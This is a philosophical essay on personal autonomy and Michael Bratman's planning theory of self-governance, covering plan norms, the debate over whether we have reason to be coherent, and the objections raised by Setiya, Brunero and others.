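# Whether a rational agent has reason to be autonomous, and whether it will pursue its autonomy

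## What it means for an agent to govern itself

In the philosophy of action, autonomy is self-governance. An agent is autonomous when its thought and action follow its own practical standpoint, meaning the ends, plans and policies that settle where it stands on what to do. Most adults govern themselves in this sense some of the time. They also sometimes fail, for example by giving in to a craving they would rather not have, or by letting a month pass without deciding how to spend it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* gives two reasons why most people want to be autonomous: they want to be accountable for what they do, and they do not want to be in conflict with themselves.

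Some philosophers think that autonomy and rational agency are tied more closely than these wishes suggest. On their view a rational agent has reason to govern itself and will therefore come to care about doing so. Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford, has produced the most developed argument of this kind, and it starts from something that looks rather remote from autonomy, the making of plans. Judging the argument means keeping apart four claims that are easy to confuse:

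- Autonomy is valuable.
- An agent has a reason to be autonomous.
- Rationality requires an agent to value its autonomy, or at least favours its doing so.
- A rational agent will in fact pursue its autonomy.

Suppose that Ruth takes strong tablets every evening for a bad back. They stop the pain but leave her foggy, so from eight o'clock she does whatever is in front of her. It may well be valuable for her to govern her own evenings. But if no other drug or dose would clear her head, she can't do so, and on the common view that reasons are reasons for things an agent can do, she has no reason to be autonomous during those hours. Now suppose that a lower dose would clear her head. Ruth then has a reason to ask her doctor about it, but she may never have thought of it, and her other beliefs and desires may not commit her to it. In that case she overlooks a reason, like someone who pours milk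 without knowing it has gone sour, but her attitudes still fit together. Finally, suppose that Ruth is under rational pressure to care about governing her evenings, and that she does care. The lower dose would bring back the pain, so after thinking it over she stays on the full one. She is then rational and values her autonomy, but does not pursue it.

So anyone who wants to get from the top of the list to the bottom owes a fresh argument at every line.

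### Plans and their norms

Bratman's (1987) planning theory of intention treats intentions as elements of partial plans. On this theory, an intention is a different kind of state from a strong desire. Someone can badly want to see Lisbon and still be wondering whether to go, but once they intend to go, they have settled that question and can turn to choosing flights.

Bratman's *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017) lists four things that plans do: they settle practical questions, pose problems about means, filter the possible solutions to those problems, and guide action. Stanford News' *Humans make plans to gain autonomy over their lives, Stanford scholar says* gives the example of Anna, who wakes with a toothache and sees that she should visit a dentist. Suppose she books an appointment for Thursday at ten. This settles what she will do that morning, so she need not reconsider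 each time her tooth throbs. It also poses a problem about means, since she has to get across town. The plan filters out solutions such as a lift from a friend who is free only in the afternoon, and it rules out other errands that would take up the same hour. On Thursday, it guides her action by leading her to set out for the dentist.

Her plan on Monday is partial. It includes going to the dentist and the hour, but perhaps not the route or what she will do afterwards. Bratman argues that creatures like us make partial plans because we lack the time and computing power to work out everything in advance, and would gain little by it, since the details often depend on things we don't yet know. A planning agent settles the outline early and fills in the details later. The outline lets her coordinate Monday's thinking with Thursday's action, and her schedule with other people's.

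Plans can play this role only if they meet certain demands, called plan norms. *Consistency* requires that an agent's intentions fit with each other and with its beliefs, so that it could carry them all out. Anna violates this norm if she also plans to be at the Department of Motor Vehicles on Thursday at ten. *Means-end coherence* requires an agent to intend whatever it believes to be a necessary means to what it intends. Anna violates this norm if she intends to see the dentist, believes she will get there only if she orders a taxi, knows she will not order one without intending to, and, with time running out, still does not intend to order it. *Stability* requires an agent not to abandon its plans for no reason. Anna violates this norm if she drops the appointment on Wednesday night although the tooth still hurts and she has learned nothing new. The *Précis of Michael E. Bratman, Planning,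 Time, and Self-Governance*, a summary of his 2018 book, adds a norm of agglomerativity, which requires that separate intentions can be combined into a single larger one. This norm is so close to consistency that the two usually go together.

These demands do not apply to every attitude. In the Stanford News interview, Bratman points out that nobody worries about inconsistent wishes, such as wishing to be a millionaire and also wishing not to spend much time earning money. Ends are also less constrained than intentions. To have something as an end, in his usage, is roughly to care about it non-instrumentally, and people commonly have ends that they know they cannot realise together. A woman may care about both living near her ageing parents and a career that exists only on another continent without being irrational. But it would be irrational for her to *intend* both while believing that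 she cannot have both. This difference matters for Bratman's argument because he eventually says that a planning agent should have an end of governing itself, which is weaker than a plan to do so.

### Where the agent stands

Even if an agent satisfied every plan norm, we would still need to explain what makes its conduct self-government rather than a well-organised sequence of events inside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal autonomy explains the difficulty by comparison with politics. If the army dictates which laws the president signs, it is clearly overriding the president, because the two are separate parties with separate points of view. When a craving overpowers a person, there is only one party, and the craving is hers, so it is unclear in what sense it acted against her.

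Harry Frankfurt answered by asking where, if anywhere, "the person himself stands". He distinguished first-order desires, such as the desire for a drug, from second-order desires about which first-order desire should move the person to act. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. When he acts on it anyway, Frankfurt can say that the craving overpowered him, because he himself stood with the second-order desire.

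Gary Watson pointed out that a second-order desire is still a desire, so adding one to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". If the lower desire needs backing from a higher one before it can count as the agent's own, it is hard to see why the higher one needs none, and the series has no natural end. Frankfurt's early reply was that a person can end the series by a decisive commitment to one of his desires. Watson called that arbitrary, and Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* how Frankfurt later conceded that the notion had been "terribly obscure".

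Watson's own proposal, in *Free Agency* (1975), replaced the hierarchy of desires with a distinction between wanting and valuing. On his view, an agent acts unfreely when his own motivational system keeps him from getting what he most values. The agent's standpoint consists in his judgements about what is worth doing, and a craving, however strong, is alien to him when it makes him act against those judgements.

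This is an improvement, because a judgement about what is worth doing has a claim to authority that one more desire lacks. But such judgements do not always determine where someone stands. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and leaving to fight with the Free French. He may judge both courses worthwhile and have no way to compare them. If he comes to put his mother first, he takes a stand that his value judgements did not determine. Similarly, a parent may give her own child's welfare more weight than that of two other children, while granting that theirs matters more in total.

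Bratman fills the gap with *self-governing policies*. A policy is a general intention about what to do whenever circumstances of a certain kind arise. A self-governing policy is about deliberation itself, and settles how much weight to give a consideration in deciding what to do. For example, an editor might have a policy of giving friendship no weight when she chooses among manuscripts. She may still feel inclined to favour a friend's novel, but the policy determines where she stands on that inclination. To value something, on this account, is largely to have such a policy in its favour, so the young man can value loyalty to his mother over the Free French without believing that it is the better cause.

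Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Structures of Agency*, a review of Bratman's essay collection of that title, explains why he thinks a policy speaks for the agent when a second-order desire does not. His argument draws on a tradition going back to John Locke, in which a person remains the same person over time because of psychological ties between her earlier and later states. Intentions are especially good at forming such ties. Anna's intention on Monday refers forward to her action on Thursday, and her intention on Thursday refers back to the plan she made. A belief or a desire may last just as long, but its function does not include referring forward and back in this way. Policies are general, so they tie together more of a life than single intentions do. Bratman reasons that if these states help to make someone one continuing agent, then control by them has a good claim to be control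 by her.

The reasoning relies on the Lockean theory, which, as the reviewer notes, Bratman borrows more than he defends. The reviewer also doubts that Bratman's account fits unreflective action, which most self-governed action is. A man bent on revenge seldom reasons "I desire revenge, and this would get it"; he starts from the thought that revenge is justified. Bratman says that a policy against treating the *desire* as a reason rules out both pieces of reasoning, but the reviewer cannot see how it rules out the second, which never mentions the desire. A natural repair is a policy of giving revenge itself no weight, and Bratman's later phrase "policies about weights for deliberation" leaves room for that. The case of the parent is harder to repair. The reviewer asks why a policy of favouring one's own child is not irrational in someone who admits that the other children's welfare matters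 more. One can answer that an irrational policy would still show where she stands, but that is awkward for Bratman, who wants self-governance to involve some responsiveness to reasons.

Another objection, in De Mello Ribeiro's *Bratman, Autonomy, and Self-Governance*, is that there may be autonomous agency without self-governing policies. That seems right if it means that someone can act from a settled love of a friend, and act as herself, without ever having adopted a policy about how much friendship should count. The objection counts more against the claim that a practical standpoint can consist only of policies than against the idea of such a standpoint. In his essays on the subject, Bratman mostly claims to show one way self-governance could work, and in his 2017 account the standpoint includes the agent's ends and plans for extended activities, along with policies about how much weight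 to give different considerations.

For an agent to govern itself at a given time, that account requires that the agent's standpoint guide its choice, that the choice accord with the standpoint, and that the standpoint be coherent enough to amount to a clear place where the agent stands. Governing oneself *over* time also requires the right connections between one's choices at different moments.

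Self-governance does not require an inner controller. A further self that surveyed the agent's desires and directed her actions would explain nothing, since we would have to ask what made *its* decisions self-governed, and answer with another self inside it. Bratman's *Planning Agency, Autonomous Agency* (2005) starts from ordinary explanations, such as that a woman raised her arm because she wanted to warn her friend. The explanation mentions the woman because the want is hers, but the want is what explains the action. Bratman calls explanations of this kind "nonhomuncular", and he explains self-governance in the same way. An agent governs herself when attitudes with the right role in her psychology guide what she thinks and does, and her governing consists in that guidance.

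### Independence, freedom and Kant's autonomy

On an account like this, autonomy depends on how an agent's attitudes relate to one another, not on where they came from or whether they are correct. Other theories add conditions on these points. Some require that the agent be able to appreciate the reasons there really are, and others that the agent be able to revise its motives by reasoning about them. Incompatibilists hold that nobody governs an action that outside causes determined. The case for extra conditions is strongest when a person has been indoctrinated, since the person's policies may be perfectly coherent even though somebody else instilled them. Bratman's account, as described so far, has no ready answer to such cases.

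Indoctrination is troubling partly because it destroys independence, which is freedom from control by others. Independence and self-governance often go together, but neither guarantees the other. A monk who has thought hard about his life and taken a vow of obedience may govern himself while following another man's orders. A castaway with a gambling habit is independent but may hardly govern himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes a dispute over how sharply to distinguish the two. Some theorists insist that a person who lives under severe constraint from others is not autonomous, even if she freely chose it. Their critics reply that this builds one approved way of life into the concept. Given the distinction, an argument that a rational agent should care about governing itself does not yet show that it should resist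 direction by others.

Autonomy also differs from freedom, at least as many writers use the words. Freedom concerns whether people can do what they want, without constraints and perhaps with the resources they need to do it, while autonomy concerns whether the wants that move them are in the relevant sense their own. A prisoner may have a good deal of autonomy but little freedom.

Personal autonomy also differs from Immanuel Kant's autonomy of the will. For Kant, a will is autonomous when it gives itself the moral law, which can take no content from desire or from anything particular to the agent's situation. The law must therefore be universal, so the agent must act only on principles that they could consistently will as a law for everyone. Personal autonomy has no such restriction. An agent's practical standpoint is made up of their particular ends and attachments, and some standpoints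 are wicked. A swindler with steady plans and a clear sense of what he cares about may govern himself very well. Even if rational agents should value self-governance, it doesn't follow that they should be moral.

Joel Feinberg counted four meanings of personal autonomy: the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, a personal ideal, and a set of rights over one's own life. Bratman's theory is about the actual condition. The encyclopedia also separates basic autonomy, which most adults have, from an ideal that perhaps nobody fully attains. So pursuing autonomy can mean keeping the autonomy one already has or striving for more.

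### Reasons and coherence

The claim that an agent has a reason to be autonomous is about normative reasons, while the claim that rationality favours valuing autonomy is about structural rationality. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or an attitude. For example, the fact that milk has gone sour is a reason not to drink it, whether or not the drinker knows. Structural rationality is coherence among an agent's attitudes, whatever their content. The plan norms are demands of structural rationality.

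Brunero, in *Ambivalence, Incoherence, and Self-Governance*, gives a domestic example. His son intends to go on a bike ride. The boy believes that he will go only if he finishes his chores, and that he will finish them only if he intends to, yet he does not intend to. Nobody needs to know whether bike rides are worthwhile to see that something has gone wrong. Writing E for the end and M for the means, one can state the requirement he violates like this:

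Rationality requires that [if you intend to do E, and you believe that you will do E only if you do M, and that you will do M only if you intend to, then you intend to do M].

Because of the brackets, the requirement is what philosophers call *wide-scope*. It governs the whole combination of attitudes and leaves open how to repair it. The boy can satisfy it by intending to do his chores, by giving up the bike ride, or, if the evidence allows, by changing his mind about what the ride depends on. The requirement alone does not single out the chores, nor should it, because it also applies to a man who intends to poison his neighbour but has not yet decided to buy the poison. He is incoherent, and he has every reason to fix this by giving up the murder.

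Being coherent can thus differ from doing what one has reason to do, which raises the question of whether there is any reason to be coherent at all. Brunero notes that etiquette requires things of people who may have no reason to comply, whereas there is plausibly always some reason to do what morality requires. The norms of rationality could resemble either. Bratman answers that planning agents' reason to conform to the norms of plan rationality "derives in part from our reason to govern our own lives".

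## From coherent plans to a reason to govern oneself

Bratman offered that answer to philosophers who doubt that we have any reason to be coherent as such. Suppose that at eleven o'clock on Saturday, Brunero's son knows he must start his chores now or miss his bike ride. He still intends to ride but still does not intend to do the chores. He spends a happy hour with a comic, and at noon it begins to rain, so he could not have gone riding anyway. He was incoherent, but it is hard to name anything he lost by it. If people always have a reason to be coherent, he had one that morning, and a defender of the plan norms should be able to say what it was.

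### The charge of tidiness

Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny doubt that we have a reason to be coherent. Bratman's (2009) *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance* calls their views "myth theories" because they treat that reason as a myth. Raz grants that someone who ignores the means to his ends functions badly as an agent, but denies that this gives him a reason to change any of his attitudes. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* describes Raz's objections as special cases of a broader worry, which Kolodny explores, about whether coherence of any kind gives us reasons.

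Brunero sets out the worry by eliminating possible reasons to be coherent. One possible reason is that coherence is a means to something else we have reason to want, but becoming coherent can make things worse. A weak-willed man who wrongly believes he ought to do something harmful becomes more coherent when he finally intends to do it. He may show some strength of character in doing so, but Kolodny points out that a mafioso's crime can also show courage, and this gives him no reason to commit it. That leaves the possibility that coherence is worth having for its own sake. Kolodny finds it "outlandish" to rank such "psychic tidiness" with pleasure, friendship and knowledge. People care about friends, art and justice for their own sake, but they do not seem to weigh the neatness of their attitudes against these things.

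One reply is that planning is very useful, but only to agents who generally keep their plans coherent. This gives us a reason to be *disposed* to coherence, but not a reason to be coherent in every case. A woman may have good reason to be the sort of person who checks the gas before leaving home, but no reason to check it on the morning when she has just watched an engineer disconnect the supply. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a volume of essays on Bratman's work, the philosopher Kieran Setiya makes this objection to Bratman. Setiya thinks it would be "rule worship" to infer that anyone with good reason to engage in a general practice has reason to follow it at every opportunity. Kolodny doubts even that the disposition makes people more likely to do what they have reason to do, since they can become coherent by changing the wrong attitude. That seems too pessimistic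 about plan norms, given how much coordination depends on them, but the point about particular cases holds even if Kolodny is wrong.

A sceptic still has to explain why incoherent people seem to be doing something wrong. One explanation is that they always are, but for reasons unrelated to coherence. Whenever someone intends an end but not the means he believes necessary, either he ought not to intend the end, or he ought to intend the means, or he ought not to believe that the means are necessary. On this explanation, the only thing wrong with the man who intends to poison his neighbour is that he intends a murder he ought to give up.

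*Instrumental Rationality* (Brunero and Kolodny 2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, raises a difficulty for this. A shopper ought to take a can of beans, and there are two equally good cans on the shelf. He may intend to take the left one, but it is not true that he ought to. If he intends to take it but does not intend to reach for it, he is incoherent, although none of his attitudes is wrong on its own. The sceptic can answer that his intention to take the can is pointless, since he is not going to reach for it. Anna's case is harder for the sceptic to answer. Suppose that she ought to see the dentist and ought to order the taxi, and that she makes herself coherent by dropping her intention to see the dentist. She now has neither of the intentions she ought to have, but she has still corrected something. An explanation that mentions only the attitudes she ought to have cannot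 identify what she corrected.

Kolodny argues that coherence only seems to have authority. When we tell someone that she is being irrational, we draw her attention to what she already thinks she has reason to do, and she feels the force of her own judgement. That judgement may be false, so its force does not show that she has the reason. To answer Kolodny, Bratman has to find a real reason that applies on each occasion, including the rainy Saturday.

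### The argument of 2009

He finds it in self-governance. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent governs itself on a practical question only if there is a place where it stands on that question.
2. If an agent's intentions are inconsistent, or do not include the means it believes necessary, there is no clear place where it stands on the end concerned.
3. We have a reason to govern ourselves.
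4. So we normally have a reason to keep our intentions consistent and means-end coherent.

Premise 1 draws on Frankfurt's phrase about where "the person himself stands". A standpoint must exist to guide what an agent thinks and does.

Anna's case illustrates premise 2. She seems to include the dentist visit in her standpoint by intending to go, but she also seems to exclude it by not intending to order the taxi, without which she believes she will not get there. Bratman says that the planning attitudes in this part of her psychology do not "unequivocally either favor or reject" the visit, so there is as yet no fact about where she stands on it. Something similar holds if she plans to be both at the dentist's and at the Department of Motor Vehicles at ten on Thursday, since the first plan includes the visit and the second excludes it.

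On this argument, coherence is part of governing oneself. If it were only a means, an agent could sometimes govern himself without it. Because it is a part, Brunero's son was not governing himself with respect to the bike ride at eleven o'clock, however the weather turned out. Bratman can therefore explain what was missing that morning, which he could not do by appealing to the general usefulness of planning. He can also answer the objection that coherence is mere tidiness. On his view, self-governance is the value that belongs beside friendship and knowledge, and coherence matters because self-governance partly consists in it.

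Jonathan Way and Alex Worsnip have proposed other reasons for coherence. Way argues that incoherence is wasteful. Someone who intends an end monitors her progress towards it and stays ready to take steps, and this effort is wasted if she does not intend the means. The waste is real, but tiny in the case of the shopper and his can of beans. Worsnip thinks that we have reason to treat incoherent combinations of attitudes as off-limits when we deliberate, simply because it is fitting to do so. A sceptic who sees no point in coherence is unlikely to find this way of deliberating fitting. Bratman's proposal has an advantage over both because it connects coherence with something that people already seem to have weighty reason to want.

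The connection depends on premise 3, which Bratman assumes and Brunero grants for the sake of argument. Whether self-governance is good in itself is a separate question. The argument starts from a reason to govern oneself and arrives at a reason to be coherent. It does not show that an agent with coherent plans has a reason to govern itself, or that such an agent will care about doing so. The argument would give an agent with no reason to govern itself no reason to be coherent.

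Setiya thinks that Bratman can meet the challenge about particular cases only by deriving the plan norms from what it is to be a good agent. But he thinks this would have the unwelcome consequence that moral reasons do not apply to everyone. A person can be an excellent planner and remain unmoved by other people's needs, and if practical rationality consists wholly in being good at agency, that indifference is not irrational. The reviewer replies that the plan norms may come from the nature of planning agency and moral reasons from somewhere else. This dispute need not affect the 2009 argument if premise 3 states a genuine reason, but Setiya's worry applies if premise 3 rests only on a standard for good agents.

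The argument concerns a single time, so it covers consistency and means-end coherence but not stability. Bratman extended the idea in *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), where he argues that the plan norms "track" what a planner needs in order to govern itself, whether at one moment or across a longer stretch.

### The smoker

Because the requirement of means-end coherence is wide-scope, the would-be poisoner can comply by giving up the murder. Setiya, drawing on work by Patricia Greenspan, asked what happens when an agent cannot give up the end. He imagined a smoker who can alter neither his intention to smoke nor his belief that, in order to smoke, he must intend to buy a pack. The argument needs a *transmission principle*, which carries an "ought" from an end to whatever the end requires:

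If an agent ought, all things considered, to do E, and it cannot do E without doing M, then it ought, all things considered, to do M.

Suppose now that the smoker ought to be means-end coherent. He could in principle achieve this by dropping the intention to smoke, by dropping the belief about what smoking requires, or by coming to intend to buy a pack. He can't do either of the first two, so his only way to be coherent is to intend to buy a pack. By the transmission principle, he therefore ought to intend to buy one. This is hard to believe, because smoking is bad for him, and his inability to drop the intention to smoke doesn't make buying cigarettes a good idea.

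Bratman discusses a parallel principle for reasons, which has a similar but milder result. If the smoker has a reason to be coherent, he has a reason to intend to buy a pack only because he is stuck with an intention to smoke. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*, in which someone appears to create a reason for himself merely by forming an attitude. Setiya's conclusion is a form of *cognitivism*, the view that the demand for means-end coherence derives from demands on belief. Bratman rejects cognitivism, partly because he thinks people can intend to do something without believing they will do it.

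One way to resist Setiya's argument is to attack the transmission principle. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described a Professor Procrastinate, who is the ideal person to review a certain book but would never get round to writing the review if he accepted the invitation. They thought that he ought to write the review and yet ought not to accept, although he cannot write it without accepting. Brunero answers that accepting is necessary for writing the review but not sufficient. A weaker principle, which covers only means that are both necessary and sufficient, doesn't apply to Procrastinate but still applies to the smoker, because given his fixed attitudes, intending to buy a pack is all it takes to make him coherent.

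The principle about reasons faces a separate objection. Suppose a college can improve its policies only by unanimous vote, and one old don resists every change. Some philosophers find it absurd that a reason to improve the policies should give anyone any reason at all to kill the don. Others reply that there is such a reason, but the reasons against killing him outweigh it so heavily that it would be odd to mention it. Bratman has little to gain from accepting this objection, because his own argument requires that a reason to govern oneself also gives one a reason to be coherent, coherence being one requirement of self-governance.

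Someone might instead argue that the smoker has no intention at all, because intentions are by nature open to revision. Brunero thinks this only changes the vocabulary. If we call the smoker's state a "schmintention", it still ends his deliberation and guides his action just as an intention would. The same problem remains, because he can still be irrational about the means to what he schmintends.

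Bratman accepts both the transmission principle and Setiya's description of the smoker. He replies that the reason to be coherent exists only under certain background conditions:

In normal conditions, there is a practical reason to avoid [intending E without intending M].

The conditions are normal only if the agent can govern itself in the matter at hand. Bratman supposes that the smoker cannot give up his intention because of something like a psychological compulsion. Someone with such a compulsion cannot govern himself with respect to smoking. Like Ruth when no other drug or dose would clear her head, he has no reason to do what he cannot do. If he has no reason to govern himself here, then self-government gives him no reason to be coherent, and so coherence gives him no reason to buy a pack.

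The reply depends on the difference between a reason that is outweighed and a reason that is absent. Bratman thinks the smoker's compulsion has disabled his reason to be coherent, so nothing needs to outweigh it. Bratman still thinks the smoker violates a requirement of rationality, and so admits that someone can violate such a requirement without having a reason to comply with it. That is why the conclusion of the 2009 argument includes the word "normally".

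Bratman's formula also avoids a difficulty that Brunero and Kolodny raise in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A reason to be coherent as such would apparently have to apply to both beliefs and intentions, but reasons for belief concern what is true, while reasons for intention concern what is worth doing. For example, nobody should stop believing that the chores come first just to make a plan for a bike ride coherent. The bracketed part of the formula mentions only intentions, so Bratman can hold the agent's belief fixed and need not offer a practical reason for changing it.

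Brunero replied in *Self-Governance, Means-Ends Coherence, and Unalterable Ends* (2010) that an intention may be unalterable for reasons that have nothing to do with compulsion. For example, a smoker intends to smoke, realizes he needs a pack, and forms the intention to buy one. Unknown to him, an intervener would stop him from revising his intention to smoke if he tried. He never tries, so the intervener never acts. The smoker seems to govern himself, although his end is harmful and he cannot give it up. Bratman therefore can no longer say that the reason to be coherent has lapsed.

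Bratman could insist that self-governance requires intentions that the agent can revise. That response seems weak, because the man would think and act in exactly the same way if the intervener were absent, and it is hard to see how someone who does nothing could deprive him of self-governance. But if the man does govern himself, he has a reason to be coherent, and by transmission a reason to intend to buy cigarettes. His neighbour, who smokes in the same frame of mind with no intervener nearby, gets no such reason from the principle, because he can become coherent by giving up smoking. Bratman's best course may be to accept this odd difference and add that the harm of smoking easily outweighs the reason. Admitting that the man has a weak reason to intend to buy a pack is less embarrassing than concluding that he ought to, but the reason is still bootstrapped.

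### Clear standpoints in incoherent agents

In a later chapter, Brunero argues against premise 2 with a case that has no intervener. A professor intends to propose revisions to his department's graduate programme. He believes he must get a draft to his colleagues before the next meeting, but he gets distracted and never forms the intention to write one. He is furious with himself, because he thinks the changes are important. He believes he ought to make them, his deepest values favour them, no higher-order desire of his opposes them, and he has a policy of giving weight to improving the programme whenever he deliberates. He is plainly means-end incoherent, but it is also plain that he stands in favour of the revisions.

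Frankfurt himself allowed that someone can have conflicting attitudes and still have a clear standpoint, since his unwilling addict knows which side he is on. Bratman concluded that an agent with incoherent plans lacks a clear standpoint, but he considered only the agent's intention to reach the end and the missing intention to take the means. Brunero asks why we should look only there. The professor's other attitudes determine where he stands, whichever theory of self-governance one uses to identify the attitudes that make up his standpoint. If so, Bratman's argument yields *too few reasons*, because it leaves the professor with no reason of self-governance to repair his incoherence.

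The professor's policies favour the revisions, and policies are planning attitudes, so it would not help Bratman to reply that only planning attitudes determine where someone stands.

Brunero suggests a more promising repair. Besides having a standpoint, a self-governing agent may also need to act on it when the occasion comes, and means-end incoherence prevents this. Brunero offers the idea as a rough sketch, but it fits Bratman's 2017 account of self-governance, which requires an agent's standpoint to guide its choices. The professor has a standpoint on the graduate programme, but it is not guiding his choices.

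The repair also fits how philosophers now formulate the requirement. An agent is means-end incoherent only if it believes that it must intend the means *now*. A student who intends to earn a doctorate but does not yet intend to submit the final paperwork is not incoherent, since she may trust herself to do so when the time comes. Incoherence thus arises only when the agent believes that failing to intend the means will prevent it from reaching the end, which is also when its standpoint ought to be guiding it.

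Suppose, though, that the professor's belief is false, because a colleague has already circulated a draft on his behalf. The revisions will then go ahead despite his incoherence. But he still has a reason to be coherent, because he has failed to govern this outcome. He is getting it by luck, through his colleague's work, and his own standpoint did not guide him to it. The repair therefore seems to answer the original objection for means-end coherence.

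Inconsistent intentions are a harder case. Suppose Anna wholeheartedly intends to go to the dentist on Thursday, but also has a stray intention to be at the Department of Motor Vehicles at the same hour. She dislikes this second intention and keeps meaning to drop it. On Thursday she goes to the dentist without hesitating. Her intentions were inconsistent until then, but it is not obvious that her standpoint ever failed to guide her. Bratman could reply that the stray intention was liable to misdirect her, for instance by making her turn down a better appointment. But this would show only that inconsistency threatens self-governance on most occasions, and he needs a reason to avoid it on every occasion.

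### Blameless ambivalence

Brunero also objects that the argument yields too many reasons. Sally is choosing a career. She loves philosophy and would find an academic career fulfilling, but she also cares about certain charities, and a dull job in Silicon Valley would let her give them far more money. She identifies with both concerns. She does not prefer either career, nor does she like them equally, so there may be no clear answer to where she stands. Bratman's argument then seems to give her a reason to stop being ambivalent, and a weighty one if it is the same reason she has to avoid incoherence. Brunero thinks there is nothing wrong with Sally, because she has good reasons to feel drawn both ways and is responding to them.

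Frankfurt would have disagreed, because he considered ambivalence a "disease of the will", as irrational as holding contradictory beliefs. In his view, an ambivalent person suffers from "incoherent greed" and gets nowhere because he tries to have things both ways. If Frankfurt were right, a good theory should give Sally a reason to avoid ambivalence. But Sally can choose philosophy and succeed in it while still regretting what she might have given away. Brunero grants, for the sake of argument, that mixed feelings would make her a less effective philosopher, but he replies that rationality does not require people to take the *most effective* means to their ends. A lecturer who wants more graduate students in his classes might recruit them most effectively by promising good grades, but it is not irrational for him to choose a less effective method. Rationality requires only the means that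 an agent believes necessary, and Sally can intend all of those while remaining ambivalent.

Benjamin Kiesewetter had raised the related objection that if self-governance gives us a reason to have a stance, it also seems to give us a reason to make up our minds about every proposition on which we have suspended judgement, and to decide about every action open to us. Brunero replies on Bratman's behalf that the argument is about practical attitudes, so it implies nothing about when to form beliefs. He adds that a reason to govern oneself is not a reason to govern as many matters as possible. Someone with no plans to visit northern Maine can ignore the question of how best to drive from Bangor to Caribou in autumn. These replies do not resolve Sally's case, because her question is practical and bears directly on what she will do.

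One could accept that Sally has a reason to be wholehearted but hold that other reasons always outweigh it. Brunero thinks this would make the reason too weak to support requirements of coherence, which is its main purpose. John Broome argued that rational requirements are strict, so anyone who violates one has failed to do something she ought to have done. If other reasons often outweighed the reason to be coherent, an incoherent person might be entirely as she ought to be. Bratman therefore needs the reason to be strong in cases of incoherence, and it is unclear why it should be weak in Sally's case.

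The demand for strictness is open to dispute. Bratman describes incoherence as "pro tanto" irrational, which leaves room for exceptions, although Brunero thinks he means only rare ones. Fogal has proposed replacing strict requirements with rational pressure, which other considerations can outweigh. A weaker reason would be easier to accept in the cases of Sally and of the smoker with the intervener, but it would also be a weaker reply to Kolodny, who could say that a reason so easily outweighed is close to no reason at all.

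Brunero ends by suggesting instead that the reason to govern oneself may lapse or weaken in cases of ambivalence, since Bratman already holds that it lapses for the compulsive smoker. Brunero adds that this exception must follow from the nature of self-governance, or it will be ad hoc.

Bratman can meet that condition because his later account requires less of a standpoint than Frankfurt's ideal of wholeheartedness does. When Sartre's young man decides to stay with his mother, he still thinks his two loyalties cannot be compared. Bratman still counts him as governing himself when he acts on the decision, because one of his basic values guides him and he does not think anything outweighs it. By the same test, Sally can govern herself when she enrols in graduate school with mixed feelings. Her decision gives her a standpoint, and she can still care about the charities.

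Ambivalence then interferes with self-governance only if it stops someone from deciding. If Sally has two years before she must choose, she does not need to take a stand today. If the application deadline is tonight, she quite plausibly has some reason to choose instead of letting the date pass, but that does not make her mixed feelings a fault.

This answer requires Bratman to explain why conflicting plans are worse than conflicting concerns. His distinction between intentions and ends explains why. An agent with two intentions that cannot both succeed has not settled what to do, but an agent with two conflicting concerns can decide what to do and still keep both.

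### Every occasion, or only in general

In *Synchronic Plan Rationality* (2025), Shemmer challenges the claim about particular cases. He argues that considerations of self-governance cannot show that we have a reason to conform to the norms that govern plans at a single time on *every* occasion. Sergio Tenenbaum had argued in 2019 that Bratman's strategy fails for norms that apply over time, but had granted that it works for norms at a single time. Shemmer disputes that concession. He thinks we still have general reasons to conform to the single-time norms, and that these reasons are enough for Bratman's larger project of showing that planning attitudes are central to how agents deliberate.

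Anna's stray intention gives some support to Shemmer's conclusion, at least about consistency. But retreating to general reasons would concede a lot to the sceptics. Raz and Kolodny can agree that coherent plans are usually good to have, and Setiya's complaint was that the usual benefits don't extend to unusual cases. On that view, Brunero's son would again have had no reason to be coherent on the rainy Saturday.

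The concession matters less to whether a rational agent has reason to be autonomous. Bratman's argument takes as a premise that we have a reason to govern ourselves. If that reason did not support coherence on every occasion, we could still have it, but we would need another argument to show that we do.

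## Whether autonomy is valuable for its own sake

The obvious argument for autonomy is that if governing oneself is good, people presumably have a reason to do it where they can.

Autonomy is certainly useful. Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, describes how autonomy would matter to a follower of Jeremy Bentham, who held that only pleasure is good in itself. People are often the best judges of what they will enjoy, and they may also enjoy making their own choices, so autonomy brings them pleasure. On this view, though, pleasure from autonomy is worth no more than the same pleasure from another source. This kind of value would not help Bratman much, because Setiya's complaint about the general benefits of planning applies equally to those of self-governance.

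Darwall reads John Stuart Mill as going further and treating autonomy as itself a part of happiness. If it is, it is worth having even when it leads to nothing else. Suppose Martin took his job because a friend was leaving it, found his flat through a stranger in a pub, and plays football on Tuesdays because a team once needed a goalkeeper. It has all turned out well, and he is content. Another man has the same job, flat and football, but chose them by thinking about what he wanted. Many people would rather be the second man, which is some evidence that autonomy is good in itself. The evidence is weak because Martin's luck might run out, and it is hard to imagine his life without worrying about that.

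### Wholeheartedness

Frankfurt claimed that wholeheartedness, which is being fully resolved about where one stands, is valuable for its own sake. Wholeheartedness differs from self-governance, since a person can govern herself while having mixed feelings. But Bratman took the idea of a place where one stands from Frankfurt, so if being resolved is good in itself, having a standpoint may be too.

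The philosopher Susan Wolf objected in an essay subtitled "Frankfurt's Avoidance of Objectivity" (2002) that Frankfurt paid too little attention to whether the things people care about are worth caring about. Someone devoted to a cruel cause, for example, would probably be better for having doubts.

According to Brunero, Frankfurt replied that "other things being equal, being wholehearted is better than being ambivalent". He granted that ambivalence is sometimes better overall, but he considered it a "necessary evil" even then. On his view, the doubts of the man with the cruel cause are like a painful operation, which may be worth having but is still bad in one respect.

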